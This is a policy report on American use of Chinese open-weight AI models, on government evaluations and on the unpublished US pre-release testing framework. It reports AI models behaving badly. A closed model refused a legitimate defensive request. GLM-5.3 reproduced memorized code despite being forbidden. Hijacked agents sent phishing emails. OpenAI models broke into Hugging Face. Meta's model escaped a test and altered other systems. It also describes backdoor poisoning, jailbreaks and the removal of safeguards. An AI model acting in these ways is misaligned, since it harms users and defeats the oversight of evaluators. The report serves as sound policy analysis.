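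Someone could also hide a backdoor in a model, so that it misbehaves only when its input contains a particular phrase. War on the Rocks cites research by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in a mid-sized model. Ordinary testing would probably miss it, and further training does not reliably remove it. American models are vulnerable too, because poisoned documents can enter any developer's training data. The best protection is to limit what the model can do, since a model that can only write summaries is much less dangerous than one that can change a company's software.

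Customers can't take these precautions without knowing which model is in a product. A business with a policy against Chinese models could have bought Composer 2 in good faith, since nobody outside Cursor could examine its weights and the company had not mentioned Kimi. Disclosure rules would help with this problem, but testing the model or hosting it domestically would not. European companies that modify a Chinese model may also have their own duties under the EU AI Act.

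Finally, a company can come to depend on a supplier that changes its terms. A downloaded model keeps working under its original license, but it becomes outdated, and the next version may be closed or expensive. The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee say that new Chinese licenses already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. A company that regularly tests alternatives, as DoorDash does with DashBench, will find switching easier.

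A decision in Washington could also end the supply. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its letter to DoorDash, asked about the company's plans to replace Kimi if access became restricted. It noted that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot on July 22 of large-scale distillation and of training on Nvidia systems it was not authorized to obtain. But the chairmen wrote that distillation would not by itself establish that a model contains malicious code.

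### The joint report

The committees' investigation led to five findings. The two with the strongest support are that Chinese open-weight models are already common in the American economy but hard to track, and that companies choose them for their price, their performance and the freedom to customize them. These have the strongest support because they agree with the companies' own documents and with DoorDash's tests. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones.

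The third finding concerns distillation, and the committees add that American companies also help Chinese developers by selling them training data. They cite a press estimate that these sales total $500 million a year. The sales are mostly legal and, if the estimate is right, worth far more than the cost of the distillation that Anthropic detected.

The committees' fourth finding is that Beijing promotes open-weight models to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and that developers have begun to charge for what they used to give away. The committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who say the approach combines "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The quotation is good evidence that some people close to the government see open-weight models as a way to create dependence, but weaker evidence that Alibaba or Moonshot publishes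 models for that reason, since a company that is behind has commercial reasons to do so anyway. So far, Airbnb and DoorDash have received a useful product without paying its developers.

The last finding is that the risks grow as the models become more capable, especially at cyberattacks. The committees mention breaches at South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They also found a Chinese military tender that required DeepSeek. These are reasons to worry about publishing powerful models, but they have little to do with American companies that use them, because the attacker and the Chinese army could download DeepSeek whether or not DoorDash did.

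The chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen argue that models could be even harder to remove, because people can copy, modify and rename them.

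The comparison with Huawei is more convincing about how a cheap foreign product can spread before the government acts than about the danger. A carrier with Huawei equipment needs software updates from Huawei, and each one could bring in malicious code. A model on an American server receives no updates unless its owner installs a new version. Replacing the model also doesn't require replacing physical equipment. Judging by DoorDash's estimates, it would take months of engineering work at worst, rather than years of construction, but a company must first know that it is using a Chinese model.

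The report makes twelve recommendations. The government would support an American open-weight initiative, set a standard for tracing a model's origin and promote an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. It would systematically evaluate Chinese models and bar them from federal systems, work under federal contracts and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow process for exceptions. The tracing proposals fit the evidence best, since the committees' own example, Composer 2, was a failure of disclosure. The ban on contract work is broader, because it would treat a model that summarizes documents on an isolated American server the same as one that sends data to China.

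The committees do not seem to accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law. None of the companies immediately commented on the report when Smalley (2026) contacted them for *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that takes a hard line on China, told Smalley that companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to lower their costs. Airbnb's choice of American servers suggests that at least some companies consider security.

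### The case for using Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models attract Western companies because of the control they offer as well as their price. Anyone who has the weights can test the model for as long as they like without the developer's permission or knowledge, and the model will not change in the meantime, whereas a developer or a government can decide to change or withdraw a closed model. Companies that run the model themselves can also keep confidential data away from American AI companies, which matters to businesses that compete with them.

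Companies can also use an open-weight model when a closed one refuses a legitimate request. In 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company asked a closed American model to help analyze the attack. The model refused because it misclassified the request as an attempt at hacking. Hugging Face then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that an alliance of 37 companies, including Hugging Face, cites the incident to argue for open models in cyber defense.

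This is a strong argument for open models but not specifically for Chinese ones, since an equally capable American open model would also have worked. GLM-5.2 was useful to the defenders because it complied with their requests, which would also make it useful to an attacker. But Hugging Face had to choose from existing models, and a ban on Chinese models would have removed the one that worked.

Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, said in The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025) that if American developers are losing customers as large as Airbnb to Chinese competitors, "their approach is not working very well". That may be too harsh, because OpenAI and Anthropic can earn more from difficult work, such as the reviews that DoorDash assigned to Fable 5, than from summarizing phone calls.

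### Restrictions and their effect on start-ups

Current restrictions mainly affect governments and their suppliers. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025, and the Department of Homeland Security has since ordered civilian federal agencies to remove it from their systems. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, but the listing does not stop private businesses from using Alibaba's Qwen models.

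In July CNBC reported that the administration wanted to limit companies' use of Chinese models as well. Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* (2026) quotes a former official who expected both the administration and Congress to tell companies that they opposed the models' adoption. Such informal pressure requires no new law and is hard to challenge in court. It also affects well-known companies such as Airbnb more than start-ups that are little known in Washington.

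Start-ups responded that month, when 179 technology founders and companies asked the White House to preserve access to open-weight models, including foreign ones, and to address specific risks instead. Larger companies published a separate letter, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that most of the signers have business interests in open models. Microsoft and Google, for example, sell access to them through their cloud services. Jensen Huang also spoke up for open models, and his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that run them.

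By August the White House reportedly preferred bans on particular models to a general ban. The Commerce Department could use the power with which it banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. A ban on a model would be much harder to enforce, because Kaspersky's customers needed regular updates from the company, while a business that has already downloaded Kimi needs nothing more from its developer, Moonshot. A ban would probably work against large companies and cloud providers, which have lawyers and want to avoid fines, but fail against anyone willing to disguise the model by renaming its files.

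A selective approach would be easier to defend if officials tested the models and published the reasons for each ban. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) proposes a similar policy. The costs would still fall mainly on smaller companies. If Lindy had to return to Claude at the old prices, its cost of running models would rise tenfold, while Google would keep using its own models. Even a rule limited to federal contracts could affect start-ups with few public-sector customers, because they would have to maintain a second version of their product or give up the Chinese model altogether.

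### American open models

In its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China presents the lack of an American alternative as part of the problem. US companies including Meta, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI do publish weights. But the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, judges in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) that the models from Meta, Google and Nvidia trail Chinese ones in programming, carrying out tasks independently and general ability.

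The leading US developers have little commercial reason to publish their best models, and a weaker open model has to compete with Chinese ones that are also free to download. Nvidia has a better reason than most to publish, because every company that runs its own model needs chips. SpaceX and Cursor have shown that a well-funded company can replace Kimi for its own products. Airbnb and DoorDash will benefit from that only if SpaceX publishes the weights or charges low enough prices.

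The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a bill in Congress to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Cotton asked for a range of American models, including cheaper ones for work where price matters more than ability. A cheap closed model would also win back some customers, but it would not satisfy those who want to keep their data on their own servers.

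Support for open models would also work against export controls in one respect, because Chinese developers could download, study and build on an American open model as easily as Airbnb could. US export law would not stop them, since it exempts published software. China would gain little from a model no better than Kimi or Qwen, but more from one good enough to bring most American companies back from Chinese models.

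## US government tests of Chinese models

Between September 2025 and September 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, published six evaluations of Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 required such evaluations. CAISI must also assess how widely foreign models are used and what security weaknesses they bring. Its results matter to companies that run these models, such as Airbnb, and to officials considering bans on some of them.

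| Published | Chinese models | US models compared | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Slightly better than DeepSeek V3.1 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind |
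| July 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Mythos Preview | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models | Cyber only: well behind the best, ahead of GLM-5.2 |
| September 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 | Leading closed models | Cyber only: the best open-weight model so far |

### Ability and cost

CAISI used 19 benchmarks to compare DeepSeek's models with US models in its 2025 report. The best US model had its largest lead in software engineering and cybersecurity, where it solved over 20 percent more tasks. The comparison included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and published scores showing that it beat gpt-oss on seven of eight benchmarks. The best US models outperformed the Chinese ones but were not open-weight.

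CAISI later began to combine its benchmarks into one score with item response theory, a method from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On CAISI's published scale, 400 more points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In the evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and V4 Pro 800:

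10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

If V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should therefore solve it about 93 percent of the time. The 93 percent figure is an average over very different subjects. V4 Pro solved 97 percent of the problems in one mathematics competition, almost as many as GPT-5.5, but only 46 percent of a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 79 percent for GPT-5.5.

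DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro level with US models that were two months old, while CAISI estimated a gap of eight months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included secret tasks that DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained on. Outsiders can't check those tasks, but the estimate is close to Epoch AI's average gap of seven months.

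CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reaches the same result using 70 of the institute's own tasks. On longer attacks against simulated networks, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 closer to Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it. The agreement on the shorter tasks is good evidence that CAISI did not underrate GLM-5.2 because it is Chinese.

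Cost comparisons between US and Chinese models depend heavily on which US model is used. In 2025 CAISI reported that one US model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the US model as GPT-5 mini, a small and cheap model. By May 2026 the result had mostly reversed. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. UK AISI found a much larger saving when it compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, a flagship model. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. CAISI's comparison is more relevant to a company that needs only V4 Pro's level of ability, because it could buy the small American model instead.

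### Resistance to misuse

CAISI tests models against two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user words a harmful request so that the model complies instead of refusing. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or other material that the model reads while working for someone else.

DeepSeek's models did badly in US government tests of resistance to jailbreaking and agent hijacking in 2025. With a common jailbreak, its most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models. Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those based on leading US models to follow an attacker's instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords.

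GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek did, so DeepSeek's weakness was not a general trait of Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, though it was less resistant than closed US models to attacks that software had tailored to each model.

GLM-5.2's safeguards against harmful requests were less consistent. It refused most of the 30 plainly malicious cyber requests that CAISI wrote, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten practical tasks in developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct.

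These comparisons do not separate a model's nationality from its openness. CAISI tested the closed US models with their developers' filters switched on and the Chinese models without any added filters, which it says matches what a customer gets from each. The results are reasonable guidance for a company choosing between Claude and its own copy of GLM-5.2, but they don't show that American developers train their models to be safer. To test that, CAISI would have to run an American open-weight model on the same server and give it the same requests. Its 2025 comparison included gpt-oss, but the headline figures average the US models together, and the safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 included no American open model.

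For the ability tests, CAISI switched off the US models' filters to measure the most the models could do. Most customers can't switch the filters off, so an ordinary security team may get less help from a closed American model than its score suggests. Hugging Face had this problem when one such model refused to help it analyze an attack.

CAISI ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers rather than through their developers' services. The results apply fairly well to a business such as Airbnb that hosts its own copy of a model. They do not apply to DeepSeek's app, where the company can add filters. CAISI warns that tests through the developers' services could produce different results.

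Kimi K3 was an exception, because CAISI and UK AISI tested it before Moonshot had published the weights. They say the way the model was hosted limited them to a few cyber tests (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In one, a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best US models completed 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to break into. The institutes published these results four days before the planned release of the weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot went ahead with the release.

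### GLM-5.3

Zhipu (Z.ai) announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and warned that it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu published them on August 28. The model needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), so running it takes two H200 chips, which a criminal group could rent.

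CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, almost three weeks after the model became publicly available to download. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. GLM-5.3 scored about 61 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model can get in building an exploit from a known flaw. Kimi K3 had scored 32 percent in July.

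Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete exploits by itself, like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders in April. In Anthropic's simulated attempts, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time and never worked against protected Claude models. Anthropic sells a competing product and has long argued for restrictions on China, so this finding needs independent support.

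*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack scenarios in a test by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. But in a separate test of finding flaws that researchers had planted in public code, GLM-5.3 drew on its memory of the original code in about 80 percent of the successful runs examined. Closed models do this too. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when the researchers forbade it.

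The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee concluded that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity. Barry's comparison for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, still puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Both may be right, since GLM-5.3 came out only about four months after Mythos Preview and can do some of the same work, while Epoch combines several cyber benchmarks. Zhipu's own figures put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but behind both at exploiting them.

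The two-week delay gave Zhipu time to improve the model's refusals, but anyone with the weights could still remove them. The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee estimate that removing the safeguards would take a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. CAISI tests open models with their refusals intact, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models.

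The same month, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued an advisory on distillation that made accusations about how Chinese companies trained their models, whereas CAISI measured what one model could do. If Zhipu did distill US models, that may have helped GLM-5.3, but benchmark scores can't show where the model's abilities came from.

Criminals may already be using Chinese models. In autumn 2026, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks, among other victims. The House committees say a DeepSeek model played a role, but their account relies on public reports. Even if those reports are accurate, they don't show that the attack would have failed without the model.

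### Whether others can repeat the results

Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 and published the results on October 30. At first, GLM-5.3 did far worse than its predecessor. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the institute then found that the model had never called the tool that scores its work in 32 of the 41 tasks. After the testers changed three settings that affected how the software turned on the model's reasoning and passed it from one step to the next, the score rose from 0.61 to 8.34 out of 16.

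| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 24% | 54% | – |
| CAISI | 21% | 61% | 38% |
| Japan's institute, original settings | 18% | 4% | 33% |
| Japan's institute, changed settings | 21% | 52% | – |

With the right settings, all the testers agree that GLM-5.3 is more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 on this benchmark. CAISI's figure of 61 percent is the highest partly because it took the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute made one. Suppose a model succeeds in a third of its attempts. If the tester counts the best of three, its success rate becomes:

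1 − (2/3)³ = 70 percent

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), describes a similar practice of combining the model's results on three versions of each task. Neither method is wrong, since a real attacker can try more than once, but it would be a mistake to compare CAISI's 61 percent with another tester's result from a single attempt.

The first Japanese result also shows that a foreign tester could easily underrate a Chinese model by accident. CAISI guards against this by using the developer's recommended settings and checking that it can reproduce some of the developer's scores. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's suggested prompt for mathematics, which raised the scores by 5 to 10 percent. UK AISI says its setup probably underestimates open models slightly, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

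All three institutes belong to allied governments. But the benchmark and GLM-5.3's weights are public, so a university in China or Brazil could run the test too. The Japanese run cost about $679 at Z.ai's prices. CAISI's private tests, including those for hijacking and safeguards, are much harder to check.

ExploitBench has limits whatever settings are used. It covers known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the published solutions may have been in a model's training data. The testers also run V8 alone, without the browser's other defenses. A high score therefore does not prove that a model could break into a user's computer or find an unknown flaw.

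### Political answers and hidden behavior

In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as US models. It later found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 percent of official talking points in Chinese, but 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An American company that serves customers in English therefore has less to worry about than the 2025 comparison suggests. CAISI's reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no such test.

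Academics have found the same tendency with other methods. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 sensitive questions about China. DeepSeek refused to answer 36 percent of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3 percent.

A change in the quality of a model's work may be harder to notice than a refusal. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published tests of DeepSeek's R1 in which researchers asked for code and sometimes added irrelevant political details. Without these details, 19 percent of the programs had serious security flaws, compared with 27 percent when the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. When they said it was for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, R1 refused 45 percent of the time, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

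CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers can't explain the difference. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned this, though the effect on a Tibetan organization is the same either way. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules had taught it to associate certain words with something bad, which then affected its other work. This seems more likely than sabotage, because a saboteur would be unlikely to choose a trigger that adds only a few flawed programs when one in five is already flawed without it.

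CAISI's published tests would not have found this, because its programming benchmarks contain no such details. American models might also have triggers, on subjects that are sensitive in the United States, and testers would need to check for those just as thoroughly.

### CAISI as an examiner

When CAISI published its first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI is part of Lutnick's department and describes itself as a key element in securing American leadership in AI. Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored versions of open models, called the report a political hit piece and objected that it showed no backdoor, spyware or theft of data, though CAISI had not claimed to find any. CAISI found that outsiders could easily manipulate the models, which is a real danger for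 anyone who lets one read their email.

CAISI answers doubts about bias mainly through its methods. It says it committed to its benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance, and it publishes its settings and margins of error. It has also published results that favor Chinese developers, such as V4 Pro's lower cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. A body that only wanted to discourage the use of Chinese models would have left those out. The tone of its announcements has also changed. The 2025 announcement had "Shortcomings and Risks" in its title, while the 2026 ones are plainly worded and don't quote the Commerce Secretary.

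CAISI's choice of models to examine is harder to defend as neutral. In NIST's list of the center's publications since June 2025, every evaluation of a particular developer's models covers a Chinese developer. CAISI also tests American models under agreements with their developers, but customers can't read a similar report on the weaknesses of Claude or GPT. The reports on Chinese models include US models only for comparison. British and Japanese results support CAISI's measurements of GLM-5.2's cyber abilities, so a buyer can reasonably trust them, but still can't know what an equally thorough public examination of an American model would find.

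## The US system of voluntary testing before release

American developers submit their models to CAISI under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, and gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had wanted to beat China by innovating fast and without guardrails.

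CAISI is a civilian body and can't stop a release. In June 2026 President Trump set up a second system alongside it and gave the main role to the NSA, an intelligence agency.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to design a voluntary framework for developers to share such models with the government before release.

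The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any civilian agency, and much of what it knows is secret. But it also spies on foreign networks, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into computers. The order calls for "appropriate" limits on how the government uses the models, and leaves the details to the framework.

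The order required only consultation with the Commerce Department and doesn't mention CAISI. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. It is unclear what that instruction covered, but CAISI published reports on Chinese models in July and September.

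Developers can give the government access to their models for up to 30 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that an earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days, but that industry representatives argued this would slow product releases. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models.

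This disclaimer covers only its own section of the order. Another section preserves the agencies' existing legal powers, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against two Anthropic models ten days later. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that felt forced to cooperate could not sue based on the disclaimer.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to submit models for government testing before release. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

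### How a model goes through the process

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, after Trump had signed the order but before the framework was ready. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the release, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit who could use the model. OpenAI and Anthropic had previously chosen the first users of their strongest cyber models themselves. Two people told CNBC that the administration now dictated the choice, while a White House official said it did not approve releases.

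Both accounts may be accurate. Officials can ask a company to hold a model back without formally approving or refusing anything. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

The framework sets out more definite steps. Suppose a developer has a new closed model and wants to give its first outside partners access on October 1. During the summer it asks the government whether the model is covered, and the NSA runs its benchmark. The developer may not find out how close the model came to the threshold, because officials share such information only "as appropriate".

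A developer can't refuse the label, even if it declines to hand over its model. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, on the difficulty of challenging "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". In practice, the NSA can't easily test an unreleased model without the developer's help, so an unwanted label is more likely once a model is on sale.

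If the model is covered and the developer agrees, the government gets access from September 1. The order sets no pass mark and gives officials no power to block the release. The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together, which could include companies that run critical infrastructure. The order separately tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate.

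Early access is meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers can use the same model. A clearinghouse launched by the administration in July coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes. The 30-day period in the order comes before the release to partners, although press reports usually describe it as the last 30 days before public release. The order sets no minimum time between the partners' access and the public's. If the developer released the model to partners on October 1 and to everyone on October 2, a hospital would have one day to prepare.

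The review also comes late in development, because officials have told companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This makes sense if the aim is to test what customers will use, but it does not help with models that cause damage during development. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the attack on Hugging Face to early May, when agents were evaluating an unreleased model.

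### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline and went over it with selected companies on August 4. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. The White House did not publish the text, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended those meetings or were briefed on them.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This definition could be wider than the order's, which mentions only cyber abilities. It is narrower in another way, because it covers only closed models, while the order does not distinguish between closed and open ones. The administration could therefore bring open models into the reviews without a new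 order.

Axios also reports that submitted models must stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and that "employees" would have limited access during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, but it could also mean government employees, since the order asks for protection against insider risks when the government has access. The difference matters a great deal to developers, because if their engineers lost access to their best model for a month, work on the next one would slow down.

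The administration has given little explanation for keeping the text private. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since developers could train their models on published tasks, and the tasks might reveal which kinds of attack the NSA worries about. Companies also want to protect unreleased products. These reasons don't explain why the government can't publish who conducts a review, how it chooses trusted partners or what happens when a model looks dangerous.

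Semafor published another explanation for the secrecy, which is that there is no finished process to hide yet. The vague definitions support this. If this is right, the secrecy is less sinister, but companies were agreeing to rules that officials could fill in later.

Smaller developers object that they have to guess whether their next model might be covered. A company needs to know this months ahead, and a competitor that has read the framework can plan accordingly. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions, although Forlini's sources say some smaller companies attended the August meeting. Open-source developers also worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, and some don't know whether they could submit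 a model.

On September 9, more than 25 organizations asked Trump to publish the framework, among them the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepts that some parts may have to stay secret but argues that sharing the rest only with the largest companies could help them influence the rules and entrench their position. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which also signed, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime".

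The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text and legal basis on August 7, and sued on September 1. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) says officials are applying the framework "pursuant to unknown legal authorities". The White House still had not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including whether US developers may share covered models with foreign governments.

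Some members of Congress want a different system. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would address the complaint about secrecy, but it would still need the NSA's help to judge the most serious cyber risks.

### Closed models wait, open models don't

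The framework reportedly says that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. As a result, the government may review a new GPT or Claude for a month while a Chinese developer publishes a model of similar ability without any US review.

| Type of model | Does the framework invite a review? | Can US export controls reach it? | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US closed model, such as GPT-5.6 | Yes, if it is covered | Yes, according to the Commerce Department, though the legal basis is disputed | Yes |
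| US open-weight model | No | Possibly before publication, but not after | No |
| Chinese open-weight model, such as GLM-5.3 | No | Not once it is published | No |

Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test because the testing company had set up the test wrongly. The model then altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that this plan is no reason to test the new version less thoroughly.

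MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. Some officials had suggested these restrictions as retaliation for distillation. MacCarthy agrees with Nvidia and the association that a general ban would be a mistake, but sees no reason to exempt open models from testing.

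The usual argument against testing an open model's safeguards is that users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that users can defeat the safeguards of closed models too. That is true, but the developer of a closed model can repair the weakness or close the user's account. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall an open model after release.

A better argument for testing open models is that testers could switch off the refusals, measure what the model can do without them, and help the developer decide whether to publish. This matters more for an open model than for a closed one because the developer cannot withdraw an open model after publishing it. The system therefore excludes the models for which a test before release would be most useful.

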